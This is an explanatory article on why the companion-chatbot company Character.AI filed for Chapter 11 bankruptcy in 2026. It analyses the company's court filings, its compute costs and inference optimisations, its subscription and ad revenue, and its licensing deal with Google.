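# Why Character.AI's companion-chatbot business collapsed into bankruptcy in 2026

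## What was Character.AI, and how did it reach bankruptcy court?

Character.AI is a chatbot app on which people hold long conversations with artificial characters. It opened to the public in 2022, and a year later investors valued the company behind it at $1 billion. On 12 October 2026 the company, legally named Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. The app stayed online during the case, and in early December a buyer was waiting for a judge's permission to take over the app.

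### What people did on the app

Users picked a character that someone else had published or made their own. Making one took no programming, only typing a name, an opening line and a description of who the character was and how it talked. Chatting then worked much like texting. The user wrote a message, and a large language model (software that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly) wrote the reply in the character's voice. A detective talked differently from a dragon because the app gave the model the character's description, along with the recent conversation, before each reply.

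Much of this was role play, in which the user and a character each played a part and built up a story turn by turn. Users could leave a conversation and resume it later. In a lawsuit against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General noted that the characters included celebrities and fictional figures, and quoted a line from the company's marketing: "Characters are good at pretending to be real."

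Character.AI's product is a companion chatbot, meaning one built for continuing personal conversation or role play rather than for finishing tasks. Contrary Research's *Character.AI*, a profile of the company, contrasts it with chatbots used for looking things up or getting work done, because the developers tuned their model for conversation that felt like talking to a real companion. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) uses the companion label, but in court the company calls its product "AI entertainment." That term is disputed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general accuses the company of having marketed the app as harmless entertainment while knowing that it posed serious safety risks.

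Estimates of the audience differ about eightfold, mostly because they count different things. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint put it at more than 20 million monthly active users, meaning different people who use the service at least once in a month. The Attorney General also claimed in the complaint that over 180 million people visit the website monthly, which is hard to reconcile with the first number unless it counts visits rather than people. The company's lawyers cited about 163 million current and past users in a footnote to a bankruptcy motion. That figure includes everybody who ever used the app, even those who tried it once in 2023 and left, so the 20 million figure is more useful for judging the business.

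### From founding to petition

- 2021: Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, found the company.
- September 2022: the app opens to the public.
- March 2023: investors put in $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, leads the round.
- August 2024: Google hires both founders and takes a licence to the company's technology.
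- November 2025: the company bars users under 18 from open-ended chat.
- 2026: Colin Adams takes over as chief executive.
- 12 October 2026: Character Technologies files its bankruptcy petition.

The $1 billion figure that starts nearly every account of the collapse was the company's valuation. Investors paid $150 million for a minority of the shares, and at that price all the shares together were worth $1 billion. The company had only the $150 million to spend from that round.

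Character.AI started looking for a buyer or partner more than a year before it filed for bankruptcy, according to the account its investment banker, Adam Dunayer, gave the court (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, on the trade site PPC Land). It hired a first bank to help in August 2025, about three months before it barred minors from open-ended chat. The restriction therefore cannot have prompted the search, whatever effect it later had on the business.

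### What Chapter 11 means in this case

Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Character Technologies filed voluntarily, and its case, number 26-11603, is before Judge Brendan Shannon. A Chapter 11 filing automatically stops creditors from collecting debts and halts most lawsuits against the company, although governments keep some power to enforce safety and consumer rules.

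The day after the petition, the company asked the judge for permission to take the steps it needed to keep operating. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) describes three of these motions. The company wanted to pay up to $2.5 million to the suppliers that store its data and run its platform, to have the court restate the freeze in terms that would apply worldwide, and to keep individuals' names and addresses out of the public record. It also argued that its users are not creditors and planned to tell them about the case through its blog and app, saying that even emailing all 163 million would cost too much.

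Adams signed the first-day declaration supporting these motions, an executive's sworn account of the business and why it failed. It is the main source of information about the company's finances.

Character Technologies entered Chapter 11 to sell its assets, rather than to shed debt and carry on under the same owners or its lenders, as some companies do. It chose a sale under section 363 of the bankruptcy code, which lets a court approve the sale of a bankrupt company's assets, usually free of earlier claims on them. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company told creditors that it wanted to sell "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows. Because the company has so many opponents in court, these terms matter a good deal. A buyer can hope to take the app without the lawsuits, and the people suing must seek payment from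 the proceeds of the sale.

Such sales often start with a stalking horse bid, an initial offer, agreed before the auction, that sets the minimum others must beat. Disney made that bid here, at $20 million. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that Disney would get a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. Disney did not offer to run the app, so its bid set a minimum price for one part of the estate but not for the platform, which millions of people were using. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), posted on the day of the filing, the company told users that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a workable offer to keep it going. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition later won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December, as the company announced in *Character.ai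 Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

### What the petition reveals about the debts

Character Technologies reported assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each in its bankruptcy petition, according to a Reuters story that KSL published as *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. Companies choose these figures from preset ranges on the standard petition form.

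Character.AI ticked the same range for its assets and its debts, but the two weren't necessarily close. The company could have owned $55 million and owed $95 million, or the reverse. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the debt at "more than $50 million", which is only the bottom of that range.

Another case in the same court shows how coarse the ranges are. *Conscious Content Media, Inc. Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Rahadiana, 2025) reported that an education company had ticked $100 million to $500 million for both assets and liabilities. Hours later, Bloomberg Law's *Coding-for-Preschoolers Firm Files Bankruptcy After Covid Boom* (2025) gave the company's funded debt (the money it had borrowed) as $205.5 million.

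The value of the assets is even less certain. A chatbot company owns code, trained models, a brand and a user base, which have no market price until somebody bids for them. The two winning bids total a little over $52 million, close to the bottom of the range. Any cash the company still held would add to that.

The petition is more specific in its list of the 20 largest unsecured creditors, whose claims are not backed by collateral. Google is first, owed more than $4 million, a small part of the company's total liabilities of at least $50 million. The petition alone does not explain the rest. Some may be small bills owed to many creditors, since the company listed more than 200 creditors and other parties to notify. Some may be debts that the top-20 list excludes, such as secured loans.

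Google ranks first only among creditors whose claims have a known amount. Pennsylvania and Kentucky, which had both sued the company, are on the same list. A claim that is still before a court is a contingent liability, a possible debt whose existence or size is not yet settled. The official form lets a debtor mark such a claim as contingent, disputed or not yet fixed in amount, and leave the figure open. A debtor has good reason to do so, because it can't reliably estimate the amount and its opponents could use any estimate against it. An open figure may therefore turn out to be nothing or the largest debt in the case.

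Some potential claimants had not yet made a claim. On 14 October, the attorneys general told the court that the company had "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale would have to address. Bot Mutiny pointed out that their notice was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection. The states were reserving the right to object later, so they had no dollar amount to enter on a claim form.

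A debtor's schedules, the itemised lists of what it owns and owes, follow the petition and give better figures. Character.AI had not yet filed its schedules when it made its first requests to the court, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reported. The totals reported in the press in October were all estimates based on the boxes ticked on the petition.

### The company's own explanation

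The company explained its failure several times within two days, emphasizing different causes to different audiences. Its blog post to users listed legal problems first, citing a year of "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court application the next day, the company began with costs, writing that AI entertainment had "proven to be costly to develop and grow". It said its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its inability to generate enough cash to support the business in its present form.

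Adams, the chief executive, went further in his sworn declaration than the blog post, which could be read as describing a sound business that had run into a bad year. He wrote that "at all times" the company "has struggled with profitability". By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month, which it counted as an improvement.

The sworn account deserves more weight than the blog post because Adams signed it under penalty of perjury and creditors can check its figures against the company's books. But an oath guards better against false numbers than against selective emphasis, and Adams speaks for an interested party. The company needed the judge to approve a quick sale, and it still faced claims by states such as Kentucky and Pennsylvania. "Potential litigation related liabilities" is a mild phrase for accusations like Kentucky's, that the app encourages suicide and self-injury. Leading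 with costs also makes the failure look like ordinary commercial bad luck. The admission about profitability is easier to believe, because a company trying to attract bidders gains little by telling them it has never had a comfortable year. Adams also became chief executive only in 2026, so he is not describing his own time in charge when he discusses earlier years.

The declaration's figures reached the public through press reports, mainly Koebler (2026), *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, on the technology site 404 Media. Bot Mutiny published the same numbers the next day, but it took them from Koebler because it could not retrieve the declaration, so the two reports count as one source. Koebler presents the case as an early sign of a bursting AI bubble and is not a neutral reader. He summarizes the filings as showing that legal costs contributed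 to the bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

Dunayer, the banker, put more emphasis on litigation and regulation. In his declaration, as Rijo reported it, he agreed that the company had been in financial and operational difficulty "for several years". But he said the potential buyers whom the first bank approached had liked the product and its users, and were put off by "the litigation and regulatory overhang". He too had a purpose, to persuade the judge that a short auction would be enough, and showing that a long search had already failed helped his case. His account and Adams's can both be true. Many technology companies lose money every month and survive for years on new investment. High costs explain why Character.AI kept needing money, and the lawsuits may explain why nobody would provide it.

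## Why did running the chatbots cost so much?

Character.AI's largest known expense was compute, the processing power used to train and run its AI models. It spent $56.1 million on compute from January to August 2026, nearly three times what it spent on staff. Every reply required new computation on expensive chips, and people chatted for hours at a time, mostly without paying.

### How a single reply costs money

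Before each reply, the app splits the character's description and the recent conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has to process all of this text because it retains only what the operator stores between messages. Srivastava and Modi, writing for the cloud company DigitalOcean in January 2026, reported that requests in one Character.AI workload averaged about 5,600 tokens of input and 140 of output, or roughly 4,000 English words for a reply of about 100.

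The model then generates the reply one token at a time. Each token takes another pass through the model, so a 140-token reply takes about 140 passes. Reprocessing the whole conversation on every pass would waste a lot of computation, so the system stores the intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache and reuses them to generate the next token.

The cache saves computation but takes up scarce memory on the GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most large models). According to the software company Red Hat, gpt-oss-120b, an efficient open-weight model, leaves only 15 to 20 gigabytes free on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 0.3 gigabytes, so roughly 50 to 65 fit at once. Other designs need far more memory. In an example from DigitalOcean, 28,000 tokens of active conversation, or only about five conversations of the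 length Srivastava and Modi described, fill about 14 gigabytes, as much as the model itself takes up.

The number of conversations that fit on a GPU matters because it can generate replies for many people at the same time. On each pass, the GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes little more time for fifty conversations than for one. The more conversations fit on a GPU, the less rent the company pays for each.

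Faster replies also cost more, because the spare GPUs that shorten the wait sit partly idle. A Character.AI engineer described this trade-off in a talk summarized in ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second*.

Each reply still cost very little. Character.AI was handling over a billion queries a day in January 2026, according to a DigitalOcean press release. The company spent an average of about $7.0 million a month on compute in 2026, so one cent paid for roughly 40 queries. This estimate is uncertain because traffic may have changed after January and some of the spending may have gone on other things.

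### Why long, free chats were a hard case

An extra page view costs a social network almost nothing because its servers send a copy of the same stored post to everyone who opens it. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, and the company can rarely reuse it for anyone else. An extra hour of chatting therefore costs about as much as the hour before, or more if the conversation has grown.

The engineer in ZenML's summary drew the same contrast with the consumer apps of the 2010s. Character.AI's system fetched the entire chat history for each message and sent it across the network, which added up to 7 to 8 gigabytes a second. The service generated more than 30,000 messages a second, a typical reply took 12.5 seconds to finish, and about 400,000 connections were open at any moment.

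Role play adds to the cost because each reply depends on the earlier conversation, unlike the answer to a single factual question. Suppose each exchange adds 200 tokens to a chat. Without shortcuts, the model processes 200 tokens for the first reply, 400 for the second and 10,000 for the fiftieth, for a total of 255,000. Doubling the number of exchanges roughly quadruples that total. Operators limit this by dropping old messages and storing earlier results.

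Character.AI's users spent a lot of time chatting. Adams, the chief executive, told the court that the app had about 12 million monthly users and that active users averaged about 120 minutes a day (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). If all 12 million had used it every day, they would have chatted for about 730 million hours a month, and compute would have cost about one cent an hour. Many surely used it less often, so the real cost per hour was higher, though probably still a few cents.

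That is cheap for an hour of entertainment, and a small payment from every user would have covered it. But most users paid nothing, and the cost of serving them rose roughly in proportion to the time they spent chatting.

### How the company made replies cheaper

Character.AI's engineers worked to reduce these costs from early on, and in June 2024 the company described their methods in a post. *Optimizing AI Inference at Character.AI* (dsdanielpark, 2024), a review of that post, reports that the service was then handling over 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. The company claimed it had cut the cost of serving its users 33-fold.

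One large saving came from keeping the key-value cache after each reply. Without this method, the engineer in ZenML's summary said, "we would be bankrupt like tomorrow." Each prompt in a chat repeats almost all of the previous one and adds a little text at the end, so the system could reuse about 95% of the earlier computation. For a 5,600-token prompt, that would leave about 280 tokens to process.

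Reuse works only if the user's next message reaches a machine that can access the stored results, so the system tries to send each user back to the same machine. The earlier text must also stay the same. If the app drops an old message from the start of the prompt to make room, the model has to process everything after it again, so the engineers had to account for the cache when designing how to trim long chats.

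They also made the cache smaller, mainly by changing attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. AI News described the changes. Attention normally runs many lookups in parallel, using several sets of stored results. Character.AI made all the lookups in a layer share one set, which cut the cache eightfold compared with the design common in open-weight models (ZenML's summary gives a fivefold cut). In most layers the model could look back only 1,024 tokens, and only one layer in six covered the whole conversation. On a 5,600-token prompt, this would cut the stored results by about two-thirds. Some layers also shared a cache with each other. According to mino-park7's notes on the company's post, these changes together shrank the cache more than 20-fold without making the replies worse.

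The engineers saved more by using lower-precision arithmetic, with 8 bits for each number instead of the more common 16. This halved the memory each number needed. Developers often train a model at higher precision and round its numbers afterwards, which can make its output worse. Character.AI trained its models at 8 bits from the start, so it didn't need to round them later.

Outside researchers tested part of this in *Inference-Friendly Models With MixAttention*, which combined the short look-back with sharing between layers and found that models used much less memory and ran faster without doing worse on short or long texts. The 33-fold figure is harder to check because it compares the company's system with its earlier one, and only the company had the billing records.

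### What the company spent

Even after these savings, Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on compute in 2024. The spending figures below come from Adams's declaration, as Koebler reported it and Bot Mutiny relayed it. The 2026 monthly average and the totals for 2024 and 2025 are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Compute per month | Compute over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | about $166 million |
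| 2025 | $10 million | about $120 million |
| January–August 2026 | about $7.0 million | $56.1 million |

Over these 32 months the company spent about $342 million on compute, more than twice the $150 million it raised from investors in March 2023.

The monthly bill fell by about half between 2024 and 2026, but some of that drop probably didn't come from cheaper replies. For much of 2024 the company was still training its own models from scratch, on GPUs that could otherwise have served users. A major training run could last three months. According to ZenML's summary, the company let users wait longer for replies during these runs to free up machines. The reported totals do not separate training from inference (producing replies), or free users from subscribers.

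Compute cost about $0.35 per user per month if Character.AI had the 20 million monthly users cited in the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint of January 2026, or about $0.58 if it had the 12 million cited in the declaration. The lower count is probably the better estimate for mid-2026 because it is the company's own sworn figure, although Rijo points out that the declaration does not give a date for the count.

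If the audience did shrink that much, the savings look less impressive. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* put the audience at 20 million in February 2025, when compute cost $10 million a month, or about $0.50 per user. By this measure, the cost per user rose slightly in 2026, and the total bill fell because there were fewer users. This is only a possibility, because the two counts may use different methods and the users who stayed may have chatted more than those who left.

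### Where the cuts came from

Adams said the company had reduced its spending by moving to cheaper GPUs, adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own, and employing fewer people.

Training a language model from scratch takes many GPUs for weeks or months. A company can skip that stage by starting from an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters. It then only has to do post-training, a much shorter round of training that adjusts the model's behaviour, in this case to make it better at playing characters.

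Character.AI announced the change in August 2024, as Google was hiring the startup's founders and model-training team. Its statement, which Willison reproduced on his blog, said that many more pre-trained models had become available and that the company saw an advantage in "making greater use of third-party LLMs alongside our own." By 2025 it had stopped developing its own models and relied on ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, PYMNTS reported. DigitalOcean's press release of January 2026 still mentioned proprietary models in use, so Character.AI had not dropped its older models entirely.

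The switch meant giving up some control over running costs. Character.AI had designed its own models, called Kaiju, to be cheap to serve. Blockchain News lists three sizes, with 13, 34 and 110 billion parameters, and describes their shared caches and 8-bit numbers. A company that adopts somebody else's model mostly has to accept its architecture. But newer open-weight models also had ways to reduce running costs. Qwen3-235B, which Character.AI adopted, has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion for any one token, because much of the model is split into 128 "experts" and each token passes through only a few.

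Srivastava and Modi describe how the company moved this model to cheaper servers, rented from DigitalOcean, with eight AMD chips each. Spreading one copy of the model across all eight chips worked only slightly better than Character.AI's existing setup. The engineers then put a complete copy on each group of four chips, so each server could run two copies. They also stored the key-value cache at 8 bits, which halved its size. In the end, each server handled about 91% more requests than the old setup.

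If the servers cost the same to rent, handling 91% more requests cuts the cost per request by about 48%, close to the 50% that DigitalOcean advertised. The result comes from companies selling the hardware, covers one model and one workload, and uses an untuned system as its baseline, so it does not mean that Character.AI's whole bill halved. AMD noted that the savings gave Character.AI room to serve more users and offer more advanced models, and any money spent that way did not reduce the bill. The multi-year agreement with DigitalOcean had an eight-figure annual price, which means at least $10 million a year, or about an eighth of what the company was spending on compute in 2026.

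Pay and benefits came to $19.7 million from January to August 2026, about $2.5 million a month. The staff shrank partly because employees quit. Bot Mutiny quotes the company's admission that many left because they "began questioning Character's long-term viability."

### Why half the bill was still too much

Rijo's headline summary puts compute at 45% of costs but doesn't give the period it covers. The figure most likely covers January to August 2026, the period for which the declaration gives totals for compute and payroll. If so, total costs were about $125 million, or $15.6 million a month. August's revenue of $5.3 million and loss of $8 million to $9 million imply lower costs that month, between $13.3 million and $14.3 million. This fits with the company's description of the August loss as an improvement. The 45% could also refer to August alone, which the arithmetic would allow.

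Spending 45% of expenses on compute is not high for an AI company. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference, which put compute at about 70% of the total. But Anthropic's inference bill was only about 60% of its revenue, while Character.AI's average monthly compute bill in 2026 was about a third larger than its revenue in August, its best month.

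If the 45% covers the eight months, about $49 million went to expenses other than compute and staff. The reported figures do not break this down, though the declaration mentions legal costs and increased marketing.

Halving the compute bill again would have saved about $3.5 million a month, less than half of the August loss. Even if computing had been free, the company would have lost $1–2 million that month, assuming August's compute bill was close to the year's average. If the bill had already fallen below that average, the remaining loss would have been larger.

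## Why did more than 20 million users bring in so little revenue?

Almost everybody used Character.AI for free, and the company did not prioritize making money from them until 2025. In August 2026, its best month, it took in $5.3 million. That was about 44 cents for each of the 12 million monthly users Adams reported to the court, while compute cost about 58 cents per user.

Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, dates the figure of more than 20 million users to early 2024 in its profile *Character.AI*. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive before Adams, also used the figure.

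### Subscriptions

The paid version, c.ai+, cost $9.99 a month. *MULTIPLE PEOPLE AND BOTS ARE TYPING*, a Quartz report on the launch of group chats, gave the same price when the analytics firm Similarweb counted only 4 million monthly users. According to Sacra, subscribers got priority at busy times, faster replies, voice calls with characters and early access to new features.

Monthly subscription revenue grew from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, according to Rijo's account of Adams's declaration. Adams credited the growth to "increased marketing and other efforts", so the company spent money to get at least some of it.

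Subscription income peaked at $2.8 million a month two months before the bankruptcy, in the last month for which Adams gave a figure. The only dated figure below $1 million is from the start of 2024, though income may have dipped in between. Bot Mutiny reported the same peak and said monthly income had at times been below $1 million, but it left out the dates, which could give the impression that subscriptions had collapsed.

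### Did only 139,000 people subscribe?

After the bankruptcy, *Character.AI破产启示录* (Yang, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet DoNews, reported that only about 139,000 of more than 20 million users subscribed, or less than 0.7%. But the subscriber count was nearly two years old; Rijo notes that his site, PPC Land, had reported it in December 2024.

Yang cites The Information, a US technology news site, for the bankruptcy announcement but gives no source for the number of subscribers. Adams did not give one in his declaration either. Yang also puts operating costs at $30 million a month, which is hard to believe because it is about twice what the sworn figures imply for 2026.

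The figure of 139,000 subscribers is plausible for late 2024. At $9.99 each, they would pay about $1.4 million a month, which is between the monthly revenue of $0.6 million in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026.

The share Yang reported is too low for 2026. At full price, $2.8 million a month means about 280,000 subscribers, or about 400,000 if the company counted only what was left after a 30% app-store fee. That is between 2.3% and 3.3% of the 12 million monthly users, several times Yang's figure. The estimate would be higher if some subscribers paid discounted prices, and lower if the $2.8 million included other purchases. Even at 3.3%, about 97 users in 100 did not subscribe.

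### Advertising

Character.AI launched in-app advertising through several ad networks in mid-2025. Rijo reported that its monthly ad revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025, the first full month, to about $2.5 million in August 2026. By then ads brought in almost as much as subscriptions, which had been on sale for years.

In March 2026 the company renegotiated its deal with a large advertising provider. The new deal was programmatic, meaning software fills each ad space automatically, and combined a share of the revenue with incentives. If some of the $2.5 million came from incentive payments, a later owner might not be able to count on the same income.

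Ads accounted for most of the company's recent growth. Sacra estimated its annualised revenue at $30 million in July 2025, or about $2.5 million a month. Ads would have supplied $0.5 million of that and subscriptions most of the rest. Over the next 13 months, monthly revenue rose by about $2.8 million, of which about $2 million came from ads. The company had projected annualised revenue of $50 million by the end of 2025, and its August 2026 revenue was equivalent to about $64 million a year.

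Ad income was small for an app that people used so heavily. It came to about 21 cents per user per month, or 36% of the average compute bill. Rijo thinks the long hours people spent on the app made it attractive to advertisers, but the company would have had to earn nearly three times as much from each hour of chat to cover compute with ads alone.

### In-app purchases

Bot Mutiny reported that the company added in-app purchases in early 2026. These probably included "charms", a currency that free users spent to regenerate a reply they disliked, according to the site RoboRhythms. Regenerating replies had previously been free and unlimited, and subscribers could still do it at no extra charge.

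The published accounts of Adams's declaration give no separate figure for income from in-app purchases. In August, subscriptions and ads together brought in $5.3 million, which was also the total revenue for the month. Allowing for rounding, in-app purchases can have added no more than about $150,000, unless the company counted them as part of subscriptions. They had been available for at most a few months, so the August figure is a poor guide to what they might eventually have earned.

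### Why so few people paid

Character.AI's free version attracted a large audience but gave people most of what they came for, so they had little reason to pay. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* points out that the core chat was free and that the subscription mostly removed small annoyances, such as slow replies. Replika, another companion app, charged users earlier, which put some people off but brought in more from each person who stayed.

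Many users were also young, and teenagers often have little money of their own or need a parent's permission to pay. Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI* (2024) estimated that monthly downloads of the mobile app rose from about 1.1 million in the first half of 2024 to more than 4 million in each summer month. The firm inferred from this that children made up much of the audience. A single summer is weak evidence, because a viral trend or university holidays could produce the same jump. Teenagers' lack of money is also a better explanation for weak revenue in earlier years than in August 2026, when the company had already banned minors from open-ended chat.

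Appfigures also found that about 71% of the app's 35 million downloads came from Google Play, but most of the revenue did not. Character.AI had users all over the world, and Android phones are more common in poorer countries, where $9.99 a month is a lot to pay for a chatbot. This may partly explain the difference.

People used the app for fun, and nobody knew how much they would pay for that, as Liu (2026) observed in *一家AI明星公司申请破产*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. An employer may pay for a chatbot that helps with work, but people have to pay for role play themselves, and they have plenty of free entertainment to choose from.

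Users could also find free chatbots elsewhere. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* argues that Google, Meta and OpenAI can afford to offer character chat at a loss because it keeps people using their other products. This competition would have made it risky for Character.AI to charge more, though it does not prove that many users switched.

The company was also slow to look for revenue. Liu reported that Anand admitted it had not made revenue a priority and had only stepped up its work on subscriptions and ads in 2025.

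### Did ads and weaker models drive users away?

A company can make the paid version of its product more attractive by making the free version worse, and Character.AI did this to some extent. RoboRhythms, a weak source, lists daily message limits, ads in the middle of chats and slower replies at busy times among the changes for free users. *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026), a report in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine, also mentions complaints about limits, ads and worse conversations.

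Some users were furious. 404 Media found several Reddit forums where people protested the changes or looked for other apps. On the main Character.AI forum, which the company helped moderate, popular posts included "Character ai is dead" and "Anybody else quitting?" When employees asked for feedback on a new chat model, PipSqueak 2, they got about 1,000 comments, almost all negative. The top comment called the model "way over dramatic".

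These complaints show that many committed users disliked the changes, but not how many left. Even if a different person wrote each of the 1,000 comments, that would be about one in 12,000 monthly users. Angry users are also more likely to post, and some who threaten to quit end up staying.

Reported monthly users fell from 20 million to 12 million, but the two counts may not be comparable, and the ban on open-ended chat for minors could account for much of the drop. Average use appears to have risen from 75 minutes a day, a figure Liu attributes to Anand, to the 120 minutes given in Adams's declaration. The most casual users may have left, or the company may have changed how it measured time.

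Revenue did not fall either. Subscription and ad revenue were both at their highest reported levels in August 2026, after the new limits and ads had arrived. Some people may have subscribed to escape them. The company has not published records of who cancelled or stopped chatting after each change, which would be needed to separate these effects.

Koebler argues that making the product worse to save money did not work. It did not save the company, but it may have reduced the losses. On average, when a free user quit, the company lost about 21 cents a month in advertising revenue and saved up to 58 cents in compute. The saving was probably smaller, because some of the compute bill did not depend on the number of users. The company lost much more when a subscriber quit.

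### One month's accounts in mid-2026

The published figures allow a rough monthly account. Revenue and the loss are for August 2026. Compute and payroll are monthly averages for January to August, because the company gave only totals for that period.

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.3 million |
| Compute | about $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits | about $2.5 million |
| Loss after compute and payroll | about $4.2 million |
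| Loss the company reported | $8–9 million |
| Other spending needed to explain the difference | about $4–5 million |

The last line assumes that compute and payroll in August were close to their eight-month averages, but both may have been lower. If compute had fallen to $6 million, for example, other spending would have been about $5–6 million.

Some of this money went to lawyers, and some may have gone to settlements, although insurers reimbursed part of those, according to a court motion about the company's bank accounts cited in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). The company probably also spent money on marketing. The rest could include content moderation, age checks, data storage, software, insurance, outside advisers and rent, including for a New York office that the company gave up when it filed for bankruptcy.

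The loss may also include app-store fees, if the company counted the full price of a subscription as revenue and the stores' share as a cost. Those fees would be about $0.8 million a month if the stores took 30% of all subscription income, and less if many people subscribed on the website. The loss could also include accounting charges, such as the falling value of equipment, that did not use cash that month.

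Without a breakdown, it is impossible to tell how much of the $4–5 million a new owner could avoid. Legal costs from old cases might disappear after a sale, but a buyer would still need moderators and would probably have to keep advertising the app.

### How many subscribers would it have needed?

Based on the midpoint of the reported range, the company was about $8.5 million short of breaking even in August. The number of extra subscribers it needed to close that gap depends on how much of each $9.99 subscription fee it kept.

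Apple and Google have traditionally taken up to 30% of what customers pay in apps, though both have charged 15% on many subscriptions. A 30% fee would leave the company $6.99. The court motion that Rijo read shows the company also received subscription payments through Stripe, a payment processor that typically takes only a few percent. The published figures do not show how many people paid each way, so the table gives a range.

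| Fee on each subscription | Company keeps | Extra subscribers needed | Share of 12 million users | Share of 20 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $6.99 | 1.2 million | 10% | 6% |
| 15% | $8.49 | 1.0 million | 8% | 5% |
| None | $9.99 | 0.85 million | 7% | 4% |

These subscribers would have been in addition to the 280,000 to 400,000 the company probably already had. Whatever the fee, subscription income would have had to about quadruple, from its peak of $2.8 million a month to $11.3 million.

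The true number would be somewhat higher. Subscribers did not see ads, so each free user who upgraded would have stopped bringing in about 21 cents a month. Subscribers also got faster replies and no daily limits, which would have added to the compute bill if they chatted more.

Revenue was growing too slowly. Between July 2025 and August 2026, monthly revenue rose by an average of about $215,000 each month. At that rate, with costs unchanged, the company would have needed more than three years to break even and would have lost about another $170 million before then.

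## What did the company lose to Google and Disney?

Character.AI lost its founders and part of its research team to Google in August 2024. In September and October 2026 it lost its chief executive and most of its remaining staff to Disney. The Google deal brought in cash but probably made it harder to raise more. By the time Disney started hiring, the company had spent a year looking for a buyer without success.

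### How the Google deal worked

Google paid a reported $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's language models and hired Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and some of their researchers. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could keep using the models and license them to others. Google did not buy the company, which remained separate and kept its app, users and lawsuits.

The technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, calls this kind of deal a "hackquisition", in which the buyer gets the people it wants and the right to use the technology, and leaves the rest of the company behind. Siegler thinks Google paid so much mainly to get Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, after less than two years.

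### Who received the $2.7 billion?

Most of the money went to shareholders. The Information reported in August 2024 that investors would receive about 2.5 times what they had paid per share in the 2023 round. At that rate, their $150 million would return about $375 million. The founders and employees owned shares too, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his.

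The investors who had valued the company at $1 billion had made a large profit two years before the bankruptcy, so they did not lose their money in it.

After the buyout, the employees owned the company. TBPN Digest (2025), a written summary of a technology talk show, put the company's cash at about $100 million in January 2025, less than 4% of what Google paid. The company had probably kept more at first, since at its average rate for 2024 it would have spent about $69 million on compute alone in the last five months of that year.

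The $100 million is hard to reconcile with the roughly $59.4 million that, according to Rijo, the company had in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy. Compute cost about $176 million from January 2025 to August 2026. Revenue over those 20 months would have been less than $106 million even if every month had matched August 2026. Compute would therefore have used up at least $70 million of the $100 million, leaving no more than $30 million before paying salaries.

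The company either had more than $100 million in January 2025 or received other money later. It may have borrowed some, and Google may have paid in instalments. The published accounts do not show which.

### What changed after the founders left

Character.AI lost people who knew how to design models that were cheap to run. In a 2019 paper, while still at Google, Shazeer had proposed sharing stored results between lookups, one of the methods that kept Character.AI's cache small. According to press reports in 2024, about 30 of roughly 130 employees went to Google with the founders. Most of the staff stayed, but the company no longer had a team that could compete with the leading labs in research, and it turned to open-weight models from other developers.

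The Google deal probably made the company less attractive to investors. In 2023 they could back two well-known researchers who were building their own models. After the deal, those researchers worked for Google, a much larger competitor that also had a licence to the models. A new investor would have been buying a stake in a popular app that had little revenue and increasingly ran on models any rival could download.

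The buyout also removed the investors, who had the most reason to rescue the company. When a startup runs short of money, its existing investors often put in more to protect their stake. Character.AI's investors had taken their profit and had no stake left. The employees who now owned the company were unlikely to be able to cover losses of millions of dollars a month.

This argument is plausible but hard to test. According to Dunayer, the company's later banker, the potential buyers its first bank approached blamed the lawsuits and regulators. He reported no complaints about the missing founders. But the bank began its search a year after the founders left, so the feedback does not show how much more money Shazeer could have raised if he had stayed.

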